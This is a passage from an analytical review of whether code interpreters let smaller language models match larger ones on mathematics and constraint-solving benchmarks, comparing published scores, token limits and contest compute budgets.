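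A score of 43.3% is about one problem short of 47.0%, so the description was fair given the numbers Li and colleagues had. It looks less fair after the retest in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, where ToRL averaged 37.9% over 16 attempts per problem, at least 9 points behind. ToRL does better against the text-only 32-billion-parameter model that Feng and colleagues trained for their ReTool experiment, trailing it by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and 7.5 on AIME 2025. The copy they trained with an interpreter was 29.1 and 20.1 points ahead of ToRL, so the claim fails in the strong sense.

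ToRL also had an advantage unrelated to Python. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical data, while the 32-billion-parameter models started from general-purpose versions. Yang and colleagues found that before any instruction training, and without tools, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.4% on MATH, compared with 51.1% for the general-purpose Qwen2-72B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-405B. On this benchmark, specialised data made up for a more than fiftyfold difference in parameters.

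### Two 4-billion-parameter models against Qwen3-235B

The strongest recent cases come from 2026. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on five contest benchmarks, their THINC-4B averaged 78.1% with its interpreter, while Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking averaged 75.2% using text alone. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem, all from these tests.

| Model | Listed as using Python | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average |
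|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINC-4B | Yes | 88.3 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 78.1 |
| ASTER-4B | Yes | 78.8 | 84.6 | 78.8 | 73.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | No | 90.6 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 54.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | No | 79.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | No | 79.4 | 69.8 | 76.9 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 64.7 |

THINC-4B leads the large model on four of the five benchmarks, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. The two averages have margins of error of 4.4 and 5.1 points, so their intervals overlap widely. If the errors were independent, the 2.9-point difference between the averages would have a margin of about 6.7 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because both models faced the same problems and the same problems tend to be hard for both. Hwang and colleagues do not report the problem-by-problem comparison that would settle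 this. For now, the safe reading is that the two models perform about equally, which is still remarkable for a model with 4 billion parameters.

THINC-4B's lead over the 235-billion-parameter model is evidence for substitution only in the weak sense. Hwang and colleagues write that they ran every model with a Python interpreter available, but they list the larger model among those that reason only in text and don't mark it as one they prompted to write code. Using an interpreter might raise its score by the 3 points needed to cancel THINC-4B's lead. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Python raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy on mathematical tasks by more than 10 points. A rise isn't certain, though, since prompting the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to use Python made it slightly worse.

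The 32,000-token limit may also have lowered the large model's scores. Zhang and colleagues tested their own 4-billion-parameter model, ASTER-4B, with limits of about 30,000 and 90,000 tokens. The larger limit raised its scores on four benchmarks by 3.5 to 7.8 points, even though ASTER-4B does much of its calculation in Python. A model that has to write out every calculation could easily gain as much or more.

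THINC-4B beat some larger models that had interpreters. The 14-billion-parameter rStar2-Agent averaged 61.5%, the 32-billion-parameter ReTool 50.7%, and Qwen3.5-27B, which wrote THINC's training examples, 64.7%. These results appear to support the strong sense, but two of the comparisons are uneven. ReTool started from Qwen2.5, an older family, and Qwen3.5-27B had no training in THINC's code-only format and only followed examples in its prompt. Hwang and colleagues do not report how Qwen3.5-27B performs when it reasons in its usual way and can call Python freely.

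A proper test of the strong sense would put a larger model of the same generation through THINC's recipe and give both models as many tokens as they need. Hwang and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to go beyond 4 billion parameters, but they did train a 1.7-billion-parameter version, which allows a small test. It averaged 42.8% with Python, well below the 65.0% that the 4-billion-parameter starting model scored in text, so the weak sense failed across a much smaller difference in size. The gap between the two sizes was 32.8 points in text and 35.3 after THINC training. Some of this gap reflects better training, since only the larger starting model comes from Qwen's updated 2507 series.

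The evidence for ASTER-4B is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' table, it beats Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking on AIME 2025 (85.0% against 81.5%) and HMMT (73.3% against 62.5%) but trails on AIME 2024 (82.3% against 85.7%), although they write that it consistently outperforms the larger model. They took the larger model's scores from its developers' publications instead of testing it themselves, so the conditions may have differed. Hwang and colleagues tested both models under the same conditions, and ASTER-4B trailed by nearly 12 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.4 points on average.

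The comparison also depends on the version of the large model. Zhang and colleagues quote scores for its first release, from April 2025, whereas ASTER-4B started from the 2507 series, released that summer. Qwen updated the 235-billion-parameter model in the same series and reported that it scored 92.3% on AIME 2025 using text alone. ASTER-4B did not reach that score at either token limit.

Zhang and colleagues' best-known claim is that ASTER-4B surpasses DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model with 671 billion parameters, on AIME 2025. The scores are 90.0% and 89.3%, or 27.0 and 26.8 problems solved per attempt. ASTER-4B needed the 90,000-token limit to do this. At the standard limit it scored 85.0%, 4.3 points behind DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

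### GPT-OSS at two sizes, with and without tools

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains the most complete published set of comparisons for one pair of models. It reports scores for GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, with and without tools, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The effort setting is an instruction in the prompt that changes how much the model writes before it answers. OpenAI trained both models with similar methods and taught both to work with or without tools, so neither is at a disadvantage in either condition.

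GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B differ less in computation than their names suggest. The larger has 116.8 billion total parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion, a ratio of 5.6. But both are mixtures of experts, with 5.1 and 3.6 billion active parameters, a ratio of 1.4. Replacing the larger model with the smaller one therefore saves a lot of memory but less than a third of the computation per token.

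The table adds two benchmarks outside school mathematics. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions from many academic subjects. Each arrow points from the score without tools to the score with tools, and the gain comes after the two scores. The size gain is the large model's score minus the small model's score.

| Benchmark and effort | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Size gain, no tools | Size gain, both with tools |
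|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, low | 42.1 → 61.2 (+19.1) | 56.3 → 75.4 (+19.1) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2024, medium | 80.0 → 86.0 (+6.0) | 80.4 → 87.9 (+7.5) | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| AIME 2024, high | 92.1 → 96.0 (+3.9) | 95.8 → 96.6 (+0.8) | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| AIME 2025, low | 37.1 → 57.5 (+20.4) | 50.4 → 72.9 (+22.5) | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| AIME 2025, medium | 72.1 → 90.4 (+18.3) | 80.0 → 91.6 (+11.6) | 7.9 | 1.2 |
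| AIME 2025, high | 91.7 → 98.7 (+7.0) | 92.5 → 97.9 (+5.4) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| GPQA, low | 56.8 → 58.0 (+1.2) | 67.1 → 68.1 (+1.0) | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| GPQA, medium | 66.0 → 67.1 (+1.1) | 73.1 → 73.5 (+0.4) | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| GPQA, high | 71.5 → 74.2 (+2.7) | 80.1 → 80.9 (+0.8) | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| HLE, low | 4.2 → 6.3 (+2.1) | 5.2 → 9.1 (+3.9) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| HLE, medium | 7.0 → 8.8 (+1.8) | 8.6 → 11.3 (+2.7) | 1.6 | 2.5 |
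| HLE, high | 10.9 → 17.3 (+6.4) | 14.9 → 19.0 (+4.1) | 4.0 | 1.7 |

The weak sense of replacement holds very well on AIME, where the small model with tools beat the large model without them at every effort setting in both years, by 0.2 to 10.4 points. The lead was largest on AIME 2025 at medium effort, where the small model scored 90.4% with tools and the large one 80.0% without.

That same row is also the best evidence for the strong sense. When both models had tools, the large model's lead shrank from 7.9 points to 1.2, so tools could provide most of the benefit of the extra size on those problems. On AIME 2024 at medium effort, however, the lead grew from 0.4 points without tools to 1.9 with them. Both years have the same kind of problem, so the difference between their results is a fair indication of how noisy a 30-problem exam is. Tools narrowed the size gap in three of the six AIME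 rows, widened it in two and left it unchanged in one.

In the rows where the gap narrowed most convincingly, part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect. At high effort on AIME 2025, the models scored 98.7% and 97.9% with tools, which leaves each less than one problem to gain. Two models can tie on such an exam and still differ on harder problems.

At low effort, neither model is near the maximum score, and tools don't reduce the larger model's lead. They added about 20 points to each model in both years, and the larger model stayed 14 or 15 points ahead. This may be because a model that writes very little before it answers has few chances to discard a bad plan, so the larger model's better first ideas matter more. An interpreter can do little to fix a bad plan if its code runs without errors.

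Reasoning effort had a larger effect than either tools or size. Without tools, GPT-OSS-20B went from 37.1% on AIME 2025 at low effort to 91.7% at high effort, a gain of 54.6 points. The large model scored almost the same, 91.6%, with tools at medium effort. Higher effort makes the reasoning longer, and OpenAI reports that the small model writes an average of more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem. Users can therefore make a small model more accurate by letting it reason longer as well as by giving it tools.

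On GPQA, by contrast, the small model with tools trailed the large one without them at every setting, scoring 74.2% against 80.1% at high effort. Tools added at most 2.7 points to either model. OpenAI attributes the small model's weakness on such questions to its size, because they depend on knowledge, and a calculation in Python doesn't supply missing chemistry. The tools OpenAI gave these models during training also included a web browser, and the published scores don't separate its effect from Python's. On HLE, which covers many subjects and where a search could plausibly help, tools raised scores by a larger proportion, and the small model with tools scored slightly higher than the large one without.

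OpenAI also tested the models on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with and without a terminal to run their code, and scored them with ratings like those used in chess. At high effort, the small model with a terminal reached 2516, a little above the large model without one (2463) and below the large model with one (2622). At low effort, the terminal raised the large model's rating from 1595 to 1653 but lowered the small model's from 1366 to 1251, so a tool may hurt a small model that doesn't think for long.

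### OpenMath-Nemotron at four sizes

Moshkov and colleagues used their contest-winning recipe to build models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each can work in text or with Python, depending on the prompt. All four learned from the same examples, so they are a better test of size than models from different laboratories. Each arrow in the table runs from the text score to the Python score. The last column gives the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts at each problem, and the others give the average accuracy of a single attempt. The HMMT set has 196 problems, so its results are more reliable than those from the smaller AIME sets.

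| Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT | HMMT, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61.6 → 52.0 | 49.5 → 39.7 | 39.9 → 37.2 | 53.6 → 60.7 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 → 72.9 | 61.2 → 57.5 | 49.7 → 54.6 | 57.7 → 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 76.3 → 76.3 | 63.0 → 61.3 | 52.1 → 58.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 |
| 32 billion | 76.5 → 78.4 | 62.5 → 64.2 | 53.0 → 59.7 | 59.2 → 70.9 |

On a single attempt, the smallest model did worse with Python than without it on all three benchmarks, by almost 10 points on each AIME exam. The effect of Python improved with each step up in size, and only the 32-billion-parameter model gained on all three. If an interpreter mainly made up for the weaknesses of small models, the smaller models would have gained more than the larger ones.

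Much of the smallest model's trouble with Python came from unfinished attempts. It failed to give a final answer within 32,000 tokens in 40.3% of its attempts with Python, compared with 2.2% in text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.5% and 1.0%. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that smaller models use tools less consistently. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts hides this problem because unfinished attempts are not counted. With that method, Python raised the smallest model's HMMT score by 7.1 points.

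Voting also produces the most extreme example in these results of an interpreter replacing model size in the weak sense. With Python and 64 attempts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.7% on HMMT, just above the 59.2% that the 32-billion-parameter model, 21 times its size, scored with 64 attempts in text. With one attempt each, the small model scored 37.2% and the larger one 53.0%, so the small model needed many attempts to catch up.

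Giving every model an interpreter widened the largest model's lead over the smallest ones. When the models were scored on their most common answers to HMMT problems, the 32-billion-parameter model led the 1.5-billion-parameter one by 5.6 points with text alone and by 10.2 with Python. Its lead over the 7-billion-parameter model grew from 1.5 points to 4.6. The 14-billion-parameter model matched the largest with Python, at 70.9%, but it had also matched it with text alone, so the tie can't be credited to the interpreter.

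Moshkov and colleagues gave the three smaller models a second round of fine-tuning on harder problems, which improved their results in text but did little for their results with Python. They left out the largest model because the extra round made it worse. The fairest comparison therefore uses the scores from after the first round, when all four models had received the same training. On the AIME and HMMT problems combined, again taking the most common of 64 answers, Python added 9.0 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.8 at 7 billion, 11.7 at 14 billion and about 10.2 at 32 billion. The gain was roughly the same at every size, as it was for the Qwen2.5-Math models.

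### A pre-registered test outside mathematics

None of the mathematical studies fixed in advance how close the small model had to come to count as a match. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, did so for a different task, finding the functions in a software project that need changing to fix a reported problem. All the models could search and read files, and the tools under test were a search by meaning and a map of how parts of the code refer to one another. Before reading any results, Bellam registered the criterion that Qwen3-4B with these tools would count as no worse than Qwen3-32B without them only if the data ruled out a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points. The small model failed this test. On 1,250 tasks it trailed by 4.6 points, and the shortfall could have been as large as 6.0. The result also depended on the prompt, with shortfalls of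 7.4, 4.3 and 0.4 points under three wordings. The small model did gain far more from the tools than the large one, 10.1 points against 2.6 on the main set of 500 tasks. Bellam also tried putting the right function directly into the output of an ordinary text search, and the 32-billion-parameter model used it much more often than the 4-billion-parameter model did. These tools retrieve information instead of calculating, and the models had no special training with them, so a trained model with Python might do better. But a small model with an interpreter has a similar difficulty, because a correct output helps only if the model recognises what it means for the problem.

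## Generated problems in which the computation can be made longer

The computation in a contest problem has a fixed length, so a score on it mixes two abilities, finding a method and carrying it out. Problems generated by a program make these easier to separate, because changing one number makes the computation longer while the method stays the same. The program can also produce a new problem at any time, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answer in training, and a second program checks the model's answer.

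For example, a Costas array of order n is an arrangement of n marks on an n × n grid, one in each row and column, in which no two pairs of marks are the same distance and direction apart. There are 40,320 ways to place one mark in each row and column at order 8, and 479,001,600 at order 12. The same search program works for both orders if n is changed.

*MathConstraint* includes a record of DeepSeek-V4-Flash looking for a Costas array of order 10. Its first program tested two arrays the model had written from memory. Neither is a Costas array. In one, the marks in three neighbouring columns are in rows 7, 5 and 3, so the same displacement occurs twice. The program then found an array by trial and error, and a second program confirmed that the array's 45 displacements were all different.

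A pattern can make such a search unnecessary. Another problem asks for an ordering of the numbers 0 to 10 in which the gaps between neighbours are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. The same model solved it in text by alternately taking the smallest and largest numbers left: 0, 10, 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5. This pattern works at any size, so a longer version is hardly any harder for a model that knows it.

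### Making and checking 329 problems

The 329 problems in *MathConstraint* belong to 39 types, including Sudoku grids, tournament schedules and networks with prescribed properties. For each type, software picks the sizes, writes the problem in words and encodes it for a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. A problem enters the set only if the solver can settle it within an hour and at least one of six leading models gets it wrong.

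To check a model's solution, the software adds it to the original conditions and runs the solver again, so any valid solution counts. For the 101 problems that have no solution, the model only has to recognise this. A model that always answered "no solution" would therefore score 30.7%.

The researchers had earlier made an easier set of 266 problems. Ten of the twelve models averaged 80.5% on it in text, compared with 42.0% on the harder set. The solver's median time was 0.20 seconds on the easier set and 2.52 seconds on the harder one. Within the harder set, however, the solver's time is only weakly correlated with the models' accuracy (−0.15). Longer computation is therefore only part of what makes these problems hard, and the rule for admitting problems also lowers the scores.

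### What Python did to the gaps between models

The researchers ran each model twice on each problem, once in text and once with up to eight rounds of tool calls. The Python environment included three general-purpose solvers. Scores in the table are percentages, and each arrow runs from the text score to the score with Python. The last column covers only the 228 problems that have a solution.

| Model | All problems | Solvable problems |
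|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 → 80.9 | 62 → 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 → 77.5 | 45 → 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 → 72.9 | 46 → 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 → 70.5 | 19 → 66 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 → 66.6 | 43 → 56 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4 → 66.3 | 43 → 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 → 62.3 | 18 → 54 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 → 59.9 | 36 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 → 41.3 | 40 → 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0 → 36.5 | 29 → 42 |
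| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 → 36.5 | 15 → 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.5 → 31.9 | 1 → 4 |

Python raised the average accuracy of the six leading models (GPT-5.5, Grok and the two models each from Anthropic and Google) by 28 points, from 43.8% to 71.8%. This is an increase of about two thirds, though the researchers describe it as roughly doubling accuracy. The other six models gained 11 points on average.

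Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 33.2 points in text and by 2.4 points with Python. Each score has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, so the two models are practically tied with Python. This looks like strong evidence that an interpreter closes gaps between models, but we can't tell whether it makes up for a difference in size, because neither developer has published its model's parameter count.

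Pairs of models from one developer are a better guide, since the cheaper model is probably the smaller one. Opus led Sonnet by 24.1 points in text and 7.0 with Python, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led Flash-Lite by 26.8 points in text and 10.6 with Python. In both pairs, the cheaper model with Python beat the more expensive one in text, so Python substituted for size in the weak sense. It did not do so in the strong sense, although it removed more than half of the gap in each pair.

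Among the models at the bottom of the table, Llama-3.3-70B gained 23.4 points, almost entirely because it began to answer "no solution" on about 80% of the problems. It scored about one point more than it would have by always giving that answer, and it solved 4% of the solvable problems. In text, GPT-OSS-120B wrote only about 500 tokens per problem, usually answered "no solution", and was right on 95% of the unsolvable problems. With Python it found more solutions but recognised fewer unsolvable problems, so its total fell. The two DeepSeek models hardly gained, partly because 118 of the Pro model's 329 runs with Python and 148 of the Flash model's ended without a usable answer.

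### Reasoning effort and tool calls

Sonnet's text score was low because the researchers ran it without extended thinking, the long reasoning that many models produce before they answer, while they ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort. In text, Sonnet wrote 4,259 tokens per problem and Gemini wrote 11,504. Sonnet correctly answered that a solution existed but gave an invalid one on 175 problems in text and on 70 with Python.

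The researchers take this as evidence that tool calls and longer reasoning are partly interchangeable. GPT-5.5's token counts fit that view, since with Python it wrote 2,018 reasoning tokens per problem instead of 8,849 and its accuracy went up. But the researchers did not run Sonnet with extended thinking, so it is unknown how much of its 52-point gain longer reasoning alone would have produced. OpenAI's results for GPT-OSS are a more direct test because they vary reasoning effort and tools separately.

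A limit of 16,384 tokens per response also lowered some text scores. It cut off 55 of GPT-5.5's answers and 128 of Opus's, while Python brought those models 46 and 115 more correct answers. A higher limit might therefore have produced much of the same gain, as Lin and Xu's argument about which strategies fit a token budget would suggest. The limit explains little of Sonnet's gain, since Sonnet lost only 16 answers to it and gained 171 with Python.

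Sonnet also needed many rounds to catch up, averaging 5.4 per problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.3. When the researchers rescored the recorded runs as if they had stopped after four rounds, Sonnet had solved 33.7% of the problems and Gemini 50.2%, a gap of 16.5 points. Both models would probably do better if they knew about a four-round limit and could plan for it.

The extra rounds add to the cost. With Python, Sonnet cost 17.4 cents per problem and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 13.2 cents, so Sonnet was not a cheaper substitute. Flash-Lite was cheaper, at 1.5 cents per problem, but its accuracy was 10.6 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

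The models also used Python differently. Loops without a solver made up 60% of Sonnet's calls, 54% of Opus's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. Grok called the solver Z3 in 44% of its calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used solvers in more than half. The researchers label the loops brute force, but some are careful searches, such as the one for the Costas array. Models that used solvers more did not consistently gain more. Grok gained 8.5 points, while Sonnet, which mainly used loops, gained 52.

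### A hidden formula that grows

The length of the computation is easier to control in the 2026 study of depth-induced collapse, where a 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and revising its code. Each problem hides a formula that turns a row of bits (0s and 1s) into a single bit. The formula adds up a set of terms and outputs 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if even. Each term has its own switch bit and three bits from a shared set of twelve, and it equals 1 only when all four are 1.

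The model receives the first g terms and 32 example rows with their outputs. It has to identify the three shared bits in the next term, whose switch is on in every row. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

To solve the problem, the model can add up the known terms in each row and compare the result with the output. Where they disagree, the new term must equal 1, so its three bits must all be 1 in that row. The bits that are 1 in every such row are the answer. In Python this takes a few lines:

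```python
rows = []
for switches, bits, output in examples:
    known = sum(switches[j] and all(bits[i] for i in terms[j])
                for j in range(g)) % 2
    if known != output:
        rows.append(bits)
print([i for i in range(12) if all(b[i] for b in rows)])
```

The researchers call g the depth. Increasing it requires no new idea, no more examples and no change to the program. But the 32 rows require 480 term evaluations at depth 15 and 8,160 at depth 255, and a single mistake can flip a row's result.

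The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Depth | Sol, text | Sol, with code | Opus, text | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of Sol's runs with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting them as failures gives a success rate of 88%, still far above the 1% Sol got in text.

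The smaller models were Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion total parameters, each in a version that reasons at length and a version that answers more directly. Working only in text, all of them lost accuracy as the depth grew. The 30-billion-parameter reasoning model did well at small depths but was close to guessing by depth 31. With up to ten rounds of code, it was nearly perfect at the larger depths, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model also stayed accurate. Code helped the two direct-answer models too, but their accuracy still fell with depth.

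At depth 127, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model needed several rounds of code, while one program was often enough for the 30-billion-parameter model. Mistakes are probably easy to notice in this task, because a program that prints two bits or five must be wrong. Extra runs therefore made up for the smaller model's weaker programming. With enough runs, it did far better than Sol and Opus did in text at the same depth, which is substitution in the weak sense.

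The extra rounds used few extra tokens. At depth 31, token use increased by at most about 35% over text reasoning, for 4-billion-parameter models that made several calls. The 30-billion-parameter models often used fewer tokens with code than without it. Running the programs took less than a second.

A control experiment tested whether models benefit from having the program even when they can't run it. The researchers let the two reasoning models solve a problem at depth 31 with code and left the program and its output in the text. They then asked for the next term with code switched off and allowed up to three revisions. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 0.2% to 0%, and the larger one's stayed at 0.4%, which is no better than guessing. Tong and colleagues also found that writing a program helped on their algorithmic problems only if Python ran it.

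### Problems that a program can settle

These tests favour the interpreter because a program can find the answer once the model has understood the problem. In *MathConstraint*, 22 problems concern whether a network contains a group of points of a given size, with no two directly linked. For 21 of them no such group exists, so a model has to rule out every possibility. Working in text, Sonnet solved none and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 41%. With Python, all six leading models solved all 22, so those scores don't show any difference in their mathematical ability.

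Many other problems need an insight that no program supplies, so an interpreter can do less of the work. The narrowing from 33 points to 2 is therefore best read as an upper bound on how far an interpreter is likely to close a gap between models elsewhere. *From Proof to Program* (2025) gives an idea of how common such problems are. It used a language model to judge whether Python would help with a problem and whether Python alone would solve it. Python was useful but not sufficient for 1,448 of 2,569 harder problems from Omni-MATH (56%), compared with only 13 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

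Large gains also occur on questions written by people. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 68 of 100 research-level mathematics questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. But without the interpreter it used up its token budget on repeated web searches, so the 22-point gain may have little to do with calculation.

Even when a program can find the answer, models differ in how well they write it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, had three models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems and ran the programs on 4,577 instances of different sizes. When the models wrote the whole search in plain Python, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 63.4% of the instances, Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2 29.1%. DeepSeek's programs often returned a candidate solution, but 39% of these were wrong. When the models only had to describe the problem to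 a solver through a Python library, the scores rose to 70.2%, 71.6% and 43.9%. The solver helped DeepSeek most, but DeepSeek still trailed the other two models by more than 26 points.

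## Contests and cost under a fixed compute limit

Most of the tests so far gave every model as much hardware as it needed. Qwen3-235B and a 4-billion-parameter model could each write 32,000 tokens, and the scores did not account for the many more processors the large model needed. In a contest with a fixed machine and a deadline, a larger model fills more of the memory and usually writes more slowly, so it gets fewer or shorter attempts. The leading entries in such contests also run Python, so their results are relevant to substitution in the strong sense.

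The best-known contests of this kind are the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prizes. They are part of a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets set up in the hope of producing a public model able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Entrants submit a program containing an open model to the data-science competition site Kaggle, which runs it offline. The 2025 and 2026 contests each had 110 new problems that had never appeared online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Ten were examples, 50 set the public leaderboard scores during the contest, and 50 decided the final ranking.

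Every answer is a whole number, which a program can check. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) work through one of the 2025 examples in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. In a triangle ABC with BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, the bisector of the angle at B meets AC at X. A second point Y lies on the circle through A, B and X, at the same distance from C as X. The line XY meets BC at E, and the task is to write BE as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. BE is 702/49, so the answer is 751.

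In problems like this one, an interpreter can replace an insight as well as arithmetic. The short solution depends on recognising XY as the radical axis of two circles, the line of points with equal power with respect to both. One circle passes through A, B and X, and the other is centred at C. After that, only a few lines of arithmetic remain. A model with Python can instead put the triangle on a coordinate grid, compute BE as 14.3265306, and try denominators until a fraction matches.

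### The winners

Team Numina won the first prize in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems set at the level of intermediate school competitions. Its 7-billion-parameter model wrote and ran Python, and the team chose each answer by a vote among 48 attempts. In 2025 an NVIDIA team won with a 14-billion-parameter model that solved 34 of 50 harder problems in five hours on four L4 graphics processors, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

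The 2026 contest drew more than 4,000 teams and used problems of up to IMO difficulty. It allowed five hours on a single H100, a much faster processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, April 2026) gives 46 as the top leaderboard score, which is not the final result. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026), a talk by a contestant from the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that nobody reached 47, the score needed for the $1.5 million overall prize, and that the final ranking differed a good deal from the leaderboard. Sakana's entry scored 43 on the public problems and 41.5 on the private ones. The half point comes from running each entry twice and averaging the scores.

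These scores rose from 29 to the forties while the problems got harder, but the hardware, models and training also improved. The winning score in any given year doesn't measure how much Python contributed.

Commercial models were well ahead of the 2025 winner. An early version of OpenAI's o3, o3-preview, scored between 43 and 47 on the 50 public-leaderboard problems from 2025. NVIDIA's winning 34 came from the private set, so the scores are not directly comparable, and o3-preview was not bound by the contest's limits. The gap reflects a different model with far more computing power, and tools may also have played a part.

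### Fitting a 14-billion-parameter model into five hours

Moshkov and colleagues, who built the 2025 winner, had an average of 360 seconds per problem, and the problems arrived one at a time. They allotted 350 seconds to each and allowed up to 210 more for hard ones, using time left over from easier ones. Within these limits, the number of attempts they could make depended on how fast the model wrote.

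The original model generated 210 tokens per second on the contest hardware. Storing its weights in 8 bits instead of 16, and adding a small network to guess the next few tokens for the main model to check together, raised this to 554. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the 2024 AIME problems and rose by 4.6 on the 2025 problems. Storing the weights in 4 bits was a worse tradeoff, giving 436 tokens per second without the guessing network and lowering accuracy by 10 points on one exam and 6 on the other.

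At 554 tokens per second, the model can generate about 194,000 tokens in 350 seconds. The table compares three versions of the model on 256 AIME and HMMT problems. The last column is 194,000 divided by the average solution length in tokens, assuming all three versions generate tokens at the same speed.

| Version | Tokens per solution | Code runs per solution | Most common of 16 answers correct | At least one of 16 correct | Solutions in 350 seconds |
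|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 11,203 | none | 62.9% | 76.2% | 17 |
| Further trained to use Python | 15,834 | 2.73 | 66.8% | 80.1% | 12 |
| Weighted average of the two | 12,489 | 0.85 | 69.1% | 81.3% | 15 |

The version trained to use Python wrote 41% more tokens than the text version and scored 3.9 points higher. The accuracy columns don't account for the extra length, because each version got 16 attempts. Under the contest time limit, the Python version would have had time for about five fewer attempts than the text version.

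The winning entry was the third version. To make it, the team averaged the weights of the other two, giving 30% to the text model and 70% to the Python one. It ran code less than a third as often as the Python version, wrote solutions only 11% longer than the text version, and was the most accurate of the three. The team tried several ways of merging the models and was surprised that this one worked best, but doesn't explain why it did.

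Running the programs took little time. Each attempt could make at most six calls, each limited to two seconds, so it could spend at most 12 of its 350 seconds waiting for them. The model received only the first 200 characters of output. The team also stopped early when the first four or five attempts at a problem agreed, which saved time for harder ones. Nitarach, summarizing past winners, writes that this entry used 64 attempts per problem and a trained method of picking the best solution. But Moshkov and colleagues did not use that method in the contest, and 64 attempts of average length would have taken 24 minutes per problem.

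Late in the contest, the team tested whether a smaller model could match their larger one if given more attempts. Their 7-billion-parameter model, which could also run Python, did as well as or better than the 14-billion-parameter entry on AIME and HMMT. They submitted it with more attempts per problem and a higher limit on solution length, but its leaderboard scores never matched the larger model's. They suggest that either the contest problems differed from their test problems or the smaller model failed on a few very hard ones, which may not show in an average score.

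This is weak evidence against the strong sense, because the team could submit only once a day, scores varied considerably between submissions, and the report includes no figures for the 7-billion-parameter entries. A better version of the 14-billion-parameter model also failed to beat the winning entry. It generated about 10% more tokens per solution, which the team noticed too late to adjust the timing.

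### GPT-OSS-120B against GPT-OSS-20B

Nitarach's experiments in the 2026 contest come closer to a controlled test of model size. The main entry used GPT-OSS-120B without further training. Its weights filled about 75 of the processor's 80 gigabytes, leaving the rest for the working memory of eight simultaneous attempts. Each attempt could run Python with standard mathematical libraries, and variables persisted between calls. After setting aside time for start-up and delays, Nitarach had 17,100 seconds, or 342 per problem. If four of the eight attempts agreed on an answer, the system cancelled the others. Otherwise it took a vote that gave more weight to attempts in which the model's token predictions were more certain.

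Nitarach then put other models into the same system. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 50.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Attempts | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 8 | 39.3 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 8 | 31.0 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 3.6 billion | 3 | 28.3 | 3 |
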